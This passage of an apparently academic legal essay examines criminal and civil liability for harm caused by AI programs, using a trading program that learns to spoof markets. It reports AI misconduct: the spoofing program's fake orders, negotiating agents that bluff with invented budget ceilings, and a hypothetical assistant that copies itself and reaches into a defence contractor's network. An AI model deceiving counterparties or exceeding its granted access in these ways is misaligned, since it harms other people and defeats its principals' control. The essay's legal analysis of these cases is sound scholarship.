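The phrase "by its own estimate" is also a problem because many programs trained by reinforcement learning are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions score well in which situations but do not predict what an action will cause. Strictly speaking, such a program does not foresee the results of its actions, so it does not intend them. One reply is that people also act from habit, and a commuter intends to get home even if she never thinks about the route. Another is to treat the simulator in which the program trained as part of the program, since the simulator does model how orders affect prices. That seems hard to justify,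 because the simulator plays no part once the program is trading in a real market.

### Measuring how far a program acted towards an outcome

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, replaces the yes-or-no answer with two numbers. The method models the situation as a set of states, in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. It compares three probabilities of the outcome: the highest the program could have achieved by pursuing it, the lowest it could have achieved by avoiding it, and the one its actual behaviour produced.

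agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of an outcome that the program could have brought about. The intention quotient measures where its behaviour fell within that range, from 0 at the lowest probability to 1 at the highest. Suppose the trading program could have made a price rise as unlikely as 10% or as likely as 70%, and its orders made it 64% likely. Its agency is 0.60 and its intention quotient is 0.90, which is strong evidence that it acted towards a price rise.

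A car that cannot brake in time to avoid a pedestrian has almost no agency, so its quotient is uninformative. For unclear cases like this, the method is to generate similar situations, such as one where the pedestrian is visible earlier, and examine how the program would behave in them.

A high quotient does not distinguish means from side effects. A program that runs a factory at full output may also come close to maximising the factory's smoke, so it would score highly for both. The counterfactual test can distinguish them, but someone has to rerun the search, or the program, in an altered world.

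### Experiments on persistence and bluffing

In their two experiments, on building a web server and negotiating a software licence, Gervais and Nay look for cruder signs of intent. They chose persistence, adaptation and initiative because courts treat these as signs of purpose in people.

In the server experiment, Gervais and Nay randomised the order and severity of the faults. They recorded how many approaches the agent tried, how often it succeeded, when it gave up and whether it referred to earlier failures. Agents that gave up attributed their failure to the obstacles. Agents succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault occurred together. Gervais and Nay's explanation is that small fixes were useless in that case, so the agents abandoned the failing tools and, for example, switched to another programming language. In some failed trials, the agents still wrote complete code, but the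 faults prevented it from running.

In the negotiations, one agent had instructions to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents added terms that were in neither set of instructions, and sometimes moved away from their objectives temporarily to secure a wider deal. They also opened with extreme offers and invented budget ceilings.

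Gervais and Nay caution that the experiments took place in controlled settings, and that the results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood. They also disclose that an AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with minimal human steering.

A person had set the goal in the server experiment, so the agents' persistence is not evidence that they had an aim of their own. The bluffs, however, look like a means to a better deal. One could test this by running negotiations in which bluffs had no effect on the other side and seeing whether the agents stopped bluffing. Gervais and Nay report no such trials.

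Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a general score for this kind of behaviour. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, commitment over time and coherence, then average the ratings. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. At that level, they recommend safeguards such as human approval of key clauses. They call the score a proposal, not a validated benchmark.

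The score also differs from the counterfactual test in that it measures a system's capacity to pursue goals, rather than whether the system aimed at a particular result. A simple trading program that makes no long-term plans might score low and still place fake orders. But Chiappetta and Mahari point out that developers decide how much memory, planning and access to tools a system has, and so partly decide how intentional its behaviour becomes, which matters for liability.

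### Tracing the program's behaviour back to people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the program's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. After a program caused harm, a court would examine three features: its *goal-directedness* as a proxy for intent, its *predictive processing* as a proxy for foresight, and its *safety architecture* as a proxy for the care taken. The court would add these findings to a causal graph linking the program to its developer, anyone who later adapted it, the deployer and the user. It would use the graph to divide responsibility among these people, not to find the program guilty.

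In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know of any infringement. Nobody can sue the programs, and the developer can argue that the product has many lawful uses. Under their method, the court would examine the choices that made the copying possible, such as letting CreatorBot launch other programs without safeguards.

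In the trading firm example, the program is better evidence of what people intended in some versions than in others. In version A, the objective rewards the pattern, which is strong evidence against whoever wrote that objective. In versions B, C and D, the objective is plain profit and the program is the same, so its goal-directedness and predictive processing are also the same. Only the safety checks might differ. Yet the engineer in version B understood what she was launching, while nobody in version D could have. Evidence about the program can show that the price movement was no accident and that a particular test would have revealed it, but evidence of what people knew has to come from elsewhere, such as their messages and test reports.

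Gervais and Nay also want responsibility to stay with people and companies. They list five factors that would support treating a program's conduct as intentional: autonomy, persistence, inducing people to rely on it, opacity, and a high-risk setting. Persistence is evidence that a program was pursuing something. Opacity matters for a different reason, which is that a firm should not benefit from being unable to explain its own system. Gervais and Nay accept that whether conduct counts as intentional can depend on the legal purpose, so the same conduct might qualify in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

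### Punishing the program

In 2015, Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. An art project gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, where it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned the program and its purchases, except the Ecstasy, to its creators. The program chose its purchases at random, so it would fail any behavioural test of intent to buy drugs.

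Abbott and Sarch use the case to introduce the question of whether a court should ever convict a program. They focus on what they call *Hard AI Crimes*, in which a program does something that would be criminal for a person, and no one behind it is identifiably at fault. Version D is an example. They think a conviction might help deter such harm and would publicly condemn it.

Their argument depends on a thin notion of culpability. In criminal law, they say, someone is culpable if her conduct shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. A company can be culpable in this sense. If it learns through its employees that its waste is reaching a town's drinking water and carries on as before, its decision-making has given the danger too little weight. Similarly, a program might be culpable if it could take human interests and legal rules into account but behaved in a way inconsistent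 with doing so. The firm's trading program would not qualify, because it took only profit into account. Awkwardly, this means a developer could keep a program from being culpable by building it without the ability to consider the law.

Critics can reply that a person is always to blame if one looks hard enough. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law would then have to criminalise momentary lapses and tiny misjudgements, and let the police search companies for them. They also consider the objection that a program cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, and punishment must involve something normally considered unpleasant. They point out that prison is still punishment for someone who wants to go there, and that a program may have interests in the limited sense in which a plant does. If these replies fail, a court could still convict the program without punishing it.

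After making this case, Abbott and Sarch reject the idea. Legislatures would have to give programs legal personality and get around the rule that a crime requires a voluntary act. If courts treated programs like members of society, people might trust them too much. They worry most about *rights creep*, in which programs given a few rights would gradually gain more. US companies once had few rights, but the Supreme Court has since protected their political spending and some companies' religious objections.

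Abbott and Sarch would prefer the law to designate a Responsible Person for each program. By default, this would be the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial product, and otherwise the owner, developer or user. That person would commit an offence if they negligently or recklessly failed to supervise the program. This would cover version C of the trading firm example. In version D, a Responsible Person who had taken reasonable care would still be innocent unless the offence required no fault, and Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about such offences.

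### Legal personality and the A-corp

Legal personality can also serve a civil purpose by giving victims a defendant to sue. The Law Commission discusses it as a potentially radical reform but does not recommend it. It suggests that current AI systems may not be advanced enough, but are developing so fast that the question deserves discussion now. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots, and more than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood.

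Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a kind of company called the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, in *How to Count AIs*. People would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Gervais and Nay report that AI systems can already operate limited liability companies in several US states without continuous human oversight.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the practical problem behind their proposal with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection. Under the proposal, an act would count as an A-corp's only if it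 carried that A-corp's secure digital certificate, which would lead to a human owner.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to respond to legal penalties. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems in charge of an A-corp would have a reason to avoid paying damages and to keep out systems with conflicting goals. A-corps that failed to do so would tend to run out of money and disappear.

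An A-corp answers the objection that a program has no assets, but it can pay only what it owns. Suppose the trading firm's program runs an A-corp that keeps $0.5m and pays out all its profits. Manipulation earns it an extra $0.27m a month, with a 10% chance each month of a $5m judgment. If the A-corp had to pay in full, the expected cost would be $0.5m a month and manipulation would be unprofitable. Because it can lose only $0.5m, the expected cost is $0.05m and manipulation is profitable. The law would have to require more capital or insurance. Even then, the threat of a judgment would not change the trading program's behaviour, because its objective leaves out penalties. Bankruptcy could eventually remove such programs, but only after they had harmed other traders.

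Another objection is that nobody can meaningfully condemn a program. Gervais and Nay argue that a program cannot be shamed or deterred, and that an AI agent can reappear in another form, which makes later punishment ineffective. Defenders can reply that courts convict companies, which have no feelings either. But a company contains people who may be ashamed of the conviction and change how it operates. The A-corp proposal largely avoids this dispute, because it relies on incentives and does not require the program to be guilty.

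Legal personality might also shield a program's makers, if they could take the profits and leave the program with the debts. The Law Commission also raises this concern. Arbel and colleagues would keep owners potentially liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so the A-corp would be an additional defendant rather than a replacement. Abbott and Sarch note that courts can already hold liable people who abuse thinly funded companies to escape their debts.

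Gervais and Nay still think that personhood encourages people to evade liability and is unnecessary, since existing rules on agents and employers can hold the people in control liable. In versions A to C, a person or firm is at fault and can be sued. In version D, the owners could not reasonably have prevented the harm, so the other traders could recover only what the A-corp owned. If the trading firm had to pay without proof of fault, the traders could also recover from the firm's assets, and the law would not need a new kind of legal person.

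## When the company is guilty

A court can convict the trading firm but not the trading program, because only the firm is a legal person. A firm cannot act or intend anything by itself, so the law needs rules of *attribution*, which determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. Most of these rules attribute to the company the guilt of a human being who committed the crime, so they work badly when no human being did.

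### How an employee's crime becomes the company's

US federal courts use a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". It began as a civil rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. The leading criminal case is the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The Elkins Act of 1903 banned railroads from secretly discounting their published rates. New York Central's published rate for carrying sugar to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents to keep a firm of Detroit dealers from sending its sugar by water. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

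The railroad argued that the fine took money from stockholders who had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding "no valid objection in law, and every reason in public policy" for punishing a company because of its agents' knowledge and intent. The Elkins Act expressly treated an agent's act as the railroad's too, but later courts applied the same reasoning to federal crimes in general.

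This rule attributes an employee's act and state of mind to the company if she commits the whole offence, including its mental element, within the scope of her job and intending at least partly to benefit the company. It applies however junior she is and even if the company had forbidden what she did.

In version B of the trading firm example, the engineer's knowledge therefore becomes the firm's, even if the directors never heard about the cancelled orders. In version C, an engineer's awareness of the risk makes the firm reckless, but spoofing requires an intention to cancel, which no employee had. In version D, no employee had any guilty state of mind, so the firm has none either.

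Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has written most about this gap. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he reports that scholars widely agree *respondeat superior* is also too broad, because a company can be guilty when a rogue employee deliberately evades its reasonable safeguards. The trading firm therefore risks conviction if a dishonest trader places fake orders, but not if a program places the same ones. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, he warns that this difference gives companies a reason to replace employees with programs before anyone has properly tested the programs.

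### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes each employee knows only part of what would make an act criminal. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report withdrawals above $10,000, but it did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew about the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not benefit from dividing knowledge too.

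This doctrine of *collective knowledge* would help a prosecutor if, in version B, a tester understood the cancelled orders and a manager launched the program without hearing about them. Under the doctrine, the firm knowingly launched a manipulative program even though neither employee did.

The collective knowledge doctrine has limits, however. The offence in the bank's case also required wilfulness, which the jury could not find just by adding together facts that innocent employees knew. It had to find that an employee acted wilfully or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. In *United States v Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, another appeals court refused to use collective knowledge to prove the required state of mind. Although pieces of information can add up to a fact that nobody knew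 as a whole, it is much less clear that several innocent aims can add up to a guilty one.

Suppose that in version C one engineer had read about programs that learn to spoof, and another knew that nobody had inspected the winning program. If their knowledge is combined, the firm knew of the risk and knew it was launching the program unchecked. That resembles recklessness, although the *Model Penal Code* requires a conscious disregard of the risk, and here no single person disregarded it. Combining the employees' knowledge does not make the firm aware of the fake orders, because nobody knew about them and the 98% cancellation rate existed only in the firm's computer records.

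### The English directing mind and the senior manager

English courts traditionally attributed to a company only the crimes of people who were its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop had run out of the reduced packets and its manager had not noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, one of several hundred, counted as "another person". An American court would have treated his conduct as the company's.

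According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the test in practice reached only board members. It was hardest on small firms, where one or two directors oversee everything. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that in large companies, prosecutors often could not find anyone senior enough who was also guilty. English courts also did not let them combine the faults of several people to make the company guilty. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because no sufficiently senior person was individually guilty.

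Parliament widened the test for economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. From December 2023, a company was guilty of such a crime if a *senior manager* committed it while acting within her actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in making decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in managing or organising them. Job titles do not matter, and Slaughter and May suggest the term could include regional managers and heads of divisions.

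Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this rule, which covered only economic crime, with one that covers every criminal offence, for conduct after 29 June 2026. This matters for AI agents because breaking into a computer system or injuring someone is not ordinarily an economic crime. In May 2026, Slaughter and May noted that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how far down a company the term "senior manager" applies.

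Section 250 is harsher than the American rule in one respect, because the senior manager need not intend to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could in theory be guilty of fraud when a senior manager steals the company's money. Section 250 also provides no defence of reasonable procedures. Hargreaves (2026) tells practising lawyers in *Section 250* that a company is exposed however good its compliance system is.

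If no senior manager committed an offence, section 250 does not make the company guilty, however bad its compliance system is. At the trading firm, the engineer who launched the program may be too junior to count as a senior manager, but the head of trading probably does count if the program accounts for much of the business. In version C, her awareness of the risk would make the firm guilty of an offence that requires recklessness. If only the engineer was aware of the risk, the firm would be guilty under the American rule but not under the English one. In version D, neither rule would make the firm guilty.

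### Making the program part of the company

Diamantis has proposed two repairs, one for states of mind and one for acts. The first, in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), draws on a theory in the philosophy of mind that a mind includes any outside system that sufficiently assists thought, such as a calculator or a card index of addresses. By the same reasoning, a company's mind can include its computers. Courts would then sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

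Under his parity test, a company that uses a program to do an employee's job has the same mental states as a company that behaves in the same way through employees. If an employee of the trading firm had placed large orders, sold whenever the price rose, and cancelled 98% of the orders, a jury would probably infer that she intended to cancel them, and *respondeat superior* would make the firm guilty. Under parity, the firm that uses the program is guilty too.

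That result does not depend on what anyone at the firm knew, so it covers version D as well as version C. Similarly, a firm with a dishonest trader can be guilty even if nobody else could have anticipated her dishonesty. But the trader herself deserved blame, whereas in version D the firm would be convicted of an intentional crime even though nobody was at fault.

Saying that a company knows what is on its servers also stretches the word "knowledge" to mean little more than possession, because a trading firm stores far more data than its staff can read. The theory limits this by counting a system as part of a mind only if it assists thought. The firm chose its program from a ranking by profit and never consulted the order records, so the cancellation rate was arguably outside its mind. But that limit would reward the firm for not looking. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*,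 proposes formal metrics for corporate knowledge based on the same theory. A sensible metric would have to account for how easily the firm could have found the information.

Diamantis's second repair, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, concerns only acts, which matter because many legal claims are easier to prove, or only possible, if the defendant itself did the harmful thing. After a factory robot killed Wanda Holbrook in 2015, her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply claim that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act by one of them.

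Under Diamantis's proposal, a program's conduct is a company's own conduct if two conditions hold:

- Control: the company has substantial power to prevent the program from causing harm. Signs of control are the powers to design it, modify it, override its decisions and switch it off.
- Benefit: the company claims a substantial share of what the program produces.

No single power is decisive, and a company can have control indirectly, through legal or economic influence over another company. Diamantis requires both control and benefit because each condition is too broad alone. A social media company controls its platform, but abusive messages that users send through it are not automatically the company's acts. People who use a search engine benefit from it. One estimate puts its value to an average user at $17,500, while estimates of what Google earns from each user do not exceed a few hundred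 dollars. Yet it would be absurd to hold users responsible for Google's wrongs, because they have no control over the program.

The self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 meets both conditions, since Uber designed, monitored and modified its cars and could override them. Holbrook's employer, a car parts manufacturer, is a harder case because it benefited from the robot but may not have been able to modify or stop it. Diamantis accepts that courts would need a lot of evidence to apply the test and that "substantial" is vague. He thinks a simpler rule, such as always blaming the designer, would too often lead courts to blame the wrong company when one company designs a program, another owns it and a third updates it.

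The trading firm generated the program, chose it, could switch it off and kept the profits. The program's fake orders are therefore the firm's acts in every version. In versions C and D, this establishes the conduct element but not a state of mind. *Employed Algorithms* (2022), a later article by Diamantis, goes further and would make a company that meets both conditions, control and benefit, liable as if the program were a human employee.

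### Where the company's state of mind would come from

Diamantis would infer the missing mental element from patterns of harmful conduct. Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability and former policy adviser in Australia, objects in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that a pattern may be difficult to prove. Slabe notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, has described how complex and expensive such investigations are.

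The objection is weaker for trading programs than for most others. An exchange records every order, so a program that spoofs leaves thousands of examples within days. The objection is much stronger for harm that happens once, as in Abbott and Sarch's example, where the program would have to order radioactive material only once.

A pattern of harm can also mislead. A shop's faulty scale can overcharge every customer by the same amount without the shop intending to cheat, and a program that repeats a harmful act a thousand times may likewise have a defect. A court would need something like the counterfactual test of the program's aims to tell whether the program was defective or aimed at the harm. If it aimed at the harm, the court would still have to decide whether to treat that aim as the company's.

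Other scholars look for fault in the organisation. According to Diamantis, William Laufer would compare the company with an average one of similar size and structure, and consider what state of mind the average company would have had in the same circumstances. Pamela Bucy would convict a company only if its "ethos" encouraged the crime.

Australia has enacted something close to Bucy's idea. Under its federal Criminal Code of 1995, if an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court can attribute that state of mind to a company that authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this authorisation or permission by showing that the company had a *corporate culture* that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices in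 the company as a whole or in the part where the offence took place.

Suppose managers at the trading firm praised whoever found the most profitable program and mocked engineers who asked how a program made its money. In version C, that would be evidence of a culture that tolerated manipulation, even though nobody knew this program was manipulating the market. In version D, the firm could have the same culture, but it would be hard to argue that the culture led to the harm, because a careful firm would have launched the program too.

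Under the Australian test, the conduct element must still be the act of a human employee, agent or officer. A prosecutor would have to rely on the launch of the program as that act, as with the engineers themselves, or combine the test with Diamantis's rule about acts. A more basic obstacle in this example is that Australia excludes its main financial markets offences from these provisions.

### The offence of failing to prevent fraud

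Another kind of corporate offence in UK law does not require the company itself to have a guilty state of mind. Parliament first used it for bribery, in 2010, and then for tax evasion. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies it to fraud. The table sets out the elements of the fraud offence and applies them to version C.

| Element | What section 199 requires | The trading firm in version C |
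|---|---|---|
| Large organisation | A company or partnership that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36m, balance sheet total above £18m, more than 250 employees | Uncertain, since the program earns only about $16m a year |
| Associated person | An employee, agent or subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation | The engineer qualifies |
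| Fraud | That person commits a listed fraud offence, or helps someone else commit one | Doubtful, because she did not know about the fake orders |
| Intended benefit | That person intends to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients | She wanted the firm to make money |
| Defence | The organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or it was unreasonable to expect any | Weak, because a short inspection would have exposed the pattern |

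The company can be guilty even if nobody senior knew about the fraud. The penalty is a fine with no upper limit in the most serious cases. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). The prosecutor must prove the underlying fraud to the criminal standard, even if nobody charges the person who committed it. The company then has to prove its defence, but only on the balance of probabilities.

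Market manipulation is not on the list of fraud offences. A prosecutor could try charging *fraud by false representation*, arguing that a fake order falsely represents that the firm wants to trade. Someone commits this offence if she dishonestly makes a false or misleading statement, knows that it is or might be false or misleading, and intends it to cause a gain or a loss.

The program itself is very unlikely to count as the associated person. Section 199 refers throughout to a "person", and a program is neither a human being nor a company. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, so a program does not qualify just because the industry calls it an AI agent. Even if a court read these words broadly enough to cover a program, the program would still have to commit fraud. Fraud requires dishonesty, which is a judgment about what someone knew or believed. The company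 that supplied the program is usually not an associated person either, because the guidance excludes people who merely provide services *to* an organisation.

AI can still increase a company's exposure through its employees, as WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains. In the law firm's example, a listed company uses AI to draft an announcement to investors. The draft describes a major project as a profitable contract, although nobody has signed the contract yet. The finance director knows this and approves the draft anyway. He expects the signature to follow, wants the share price to rise, and assumes he can blame the software if anyone complains. That excuse would hardly help him. If he saw a real risk that the statement was misleading and chose not to check or qualify it, a jury could find that he knew it might be untrue and acted dishonestly,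 and the company would then need its defence.

Without a dishonest director, the prosecution would fail. In the Law Commission's example of unread AI messages to investors, nobody approves a statement while suspecting that it might be false, so there may be no fraud that the company failed to prevent. A prosecutor could argue that whoever set up the system made the statements through it, but would still have to prove that this person was dishonest. WilmerHale sensibly advises companies to have a person check important statements before release. But under section 199 as it stands, a company with a careless reviewer runs a risk of prosecution that a company with no reviewer may avoid.

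### An offence that starts from the harm

Slabe proposes to keep the structure of section 199 but remove the requirement of fraud. He published the proposal in August 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems that summer. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally would count as deployment. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system or any person knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

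He prefers this to extending *respondeat superior* partly because that rule ignores a company's precautions. It would treat the program's act as the company's act, making careful and careless companies equally guilty. He also thinks it helps that the offence doesn't depend on another crime, because prosecutors would not have to fit a program's behaviour into definitions written for people. He wants a criminal offence in addition to civil claims because damages only move money between two parties. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and a court could order it to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

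In version C the trading firm would probably be guilty if the other traders' losses exceeded the threshold. It developed and deployed the program, the program caused the losses, and the firm skipped an easy check. In version D, a firm would have a good defence if it had inspected its leading programs and recognised nothing wrong. A firm that had tested nothing would lack that defence, even though no test would have revealed the pattern, because the defence depends on what precautions the firm took, not whether they would have worked. Slabe's offence could avoid this result with a second defence for companies that prove reasonable precautions would have made no difference.

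Starting from harm has its own difficulty, because honest trading also costs other people money. Some of the $1.04m a month that the honest runner-up earns comes from other traders, and a program that sets lower prices can put a competitor out of business. The statute would have to specify which harms count, which is hard to do for financial losses without saying which conduct is wrongful. That brings back some of the definitions Slabe wants to avoid. Physical injury and damage to computer systems are easier cases.

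His wording also covers only a company that both developed and deployed the system. The trading firm would fall outside the offence if it had rented its program from a supplier, although it might be the only company able to inspect the trades.

The most controversial feature is the reversed burden of proof. Slabe describes the offence as essentially one of negligence in which the company has to disprove its fault. He puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence. Outsiders rarely know what tests a developer ran, what the tests showed and who decided to go ahead.

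If the jury finds the evidence about the firm's precautions evenly balanced, Slabe's rule requires it to convict. The ordinary rule would require it to acquit, and to acquit also if it thought the firm was probably careless. The difference is likely to matter often with new technology, because there may be no settled practice for judging what was reasonable, and because any precaution that failed looks inadequate afterwards. Companies may respond by producing documents to impress a jury instead of doing better tests.

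New York Central complained in 1909 that the Elkins Act destroyed the presumption of innocence. The US Supreme Court replied that a company could not challenge the statute for being unfair to individuals. American legislatures can still require defendants to prove some defences. English courts also accept this reversed burden of proof if it is proportionate. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted a reversed burden for workplace safety offences, partly because the employer knows what precautions it took and partly because those offences carried less stigma than other crimes.

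That last consideration is awkward for Slabe, who rejects strict liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that the offence is meant to express. Reversing the burden of proof reduces that risk, but some careful companies will still be unable to prove that they were careful. The more condemnation a conviction carries, the harder it is to justify convicting on evenly balanced evidence. Under a milder rule, the company would only have to produce some evidence of its precautions, and the prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. The company would still have to disclose what it did, and getting that disclosure is the main reason for reversing the burden.

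### The officer in charge

US law already uses a similar compromise for the officers of food and drug companies. In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), a company that relabelled manufacturers' drugs shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted the company's president but not the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction although he had no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v Park* (1975), inspectors found signs of rodents in a national supermarket chain's warehouse. The chain's president knew about the problem and had relied on subordinates to deal with it. The Court upheld his conviction too, because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation.

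Slabe cites both cases to show that American law can separate the person who does the act from the person who is held responsible for it. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. He has to produce some evidence that he was powerless, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. *Park* therefore does not support a full reversal of the burden of proof.

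The doctrine depends on food and drug laws that require no guilty state of mind, and the original penalties were small (Park paid $250). The doctrine would not make the head of trading guilty of spoofing, which requires intent. If Congress created a similar offence for trading programs, she would be guilty in version C because she had the authority to order an inspection, even if she had never heard that programs can learn to spoof.

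In version D she also had the authority to stop the launch, so she was not powerless in the ordinary sense, but she had no way of knowing that she should use it. The Court said in *Park* that the law demands a very high standard of foresight and vigilance from such officers, but not what is objectively impossible. The courts in the food and drug cases did not have to decide whether it is impossible to prevent a harm that nobody has yet described, when not launching the program would have prevented it.

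## Liability that does not depend on intent

Much of the law imposes liability without requiring a guilty state of mind. A driver who carelessly injures someone owes compensation even though she meant no harm, and the owner of a tiger that bites someone may owe it no matter how careful he was. Such rules avoid the main difficulty in versions C and D of the trading firm example, where nobody intended the fake orders. But they don't cover every kind of loss, and they differ on who bears the harm that remains after everyone has taken proper care.

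### Objective standards for programs

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that programs act on behalf of people and can harm others, but have no intentions in the human sense. A rule that depends on intention might therefore protect whoever uses them. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and companies behind a program to *objective standards*, which depend on how someone behaved rather than what she was thinking.

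Existing law offers two strategies for assigning liability without proof of intent. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also judge conduct by reasonableness. Where a human being would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of advisers who must put their clients' interests first, the same duty would apply when a program does the work.

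Either strategy would make the trading firm liable in version C. People in the trade know that profit-seeking programs can learn to spoof, so the fake orders were foreseeable, and it was unreasonable to launch the program without checking it. Neither strategy would make the firm liable in version D, because nobody could have foreseen the pattern. There would still be intent under the counterfactual test of a program's aims, since that test depends on what the search selected. The strategies differ if a firm knows of the risk, inspects the program carefully and misses the pattern. That firm would be liable under presumed intent but not under a test of reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin do not discuss this case, but their emphasis on reducing risk to a reasonable level suggests that the careful firm should not be liable.

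Ayres and Balkin argue that the law takes account of people's mental states mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court held that a person cannot be guilty of making threats unless he had some awareness of how others would take his words, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But Ayres and Balkin also insist that people will always answer for the program, and fear of liability can put people off useful work. This makes their argument more convincing for compensation than for punishment. Under a reasonableness test, a criminal court could convict a careless engineer of an offence that the legislature reserved for deliberate manipulators.

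They cite a US bill that took a similar approach to financial markets. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which two senators introduced in December 2023, would have removed the intent requirement for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It would have suited version C well, but that Congress ended without passing it.

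### Negligence and the price of an audit

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of loss. American courts sometimes decide whether there was a breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

Suppose a company lets a program control the refrigeration in a cold store and tells it to minimise the electricity bill. There is a 10% chance that the program will save electricity in a way that eventually causes an ammonia leak, with $2m of injuries and damage to the neighbours. A $50,000 audit would cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm from $200,000 to $40,000. Because the audit prevents $160,000 of expected harm for $50,000, skipping it is negligent.

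If the company pays for the audit and the leak happens anyway, it has not been negligent and the neighbours bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audit to the company | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Company's expected payments to victims | $0 | $40,000 |
| Victims' expected uncompensated loss | $40,000 | $0 |
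| Electricity savings the company needs to break even | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The company buys the audit under both rules, because without it the company would expect to pay $200,000. But the choice of rule can affect whether the company uses the program at all. If the program would save $70,000 of electricity, the company gains $20,000 under negligence and uses it, even though the audit and the remaining harm together cost $90,000. Under strict liability, the company would lose $20,000, so it keeps its old controls. Economists call this a difference in *activity level*, or how much of a risky activity people undertake. A company with many cold stores would automate fewer of them under strict liability.

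Strict liability can also discourage the use of programs whose benefits exceed their costs. Suppose the program's lower demand for electricity were worth another $30,000 to other users of the grid. The program would then produce $100,000 of benefit at a cost of $90,000, but the company would receive only $70,000 of that benefit and still would not use it.

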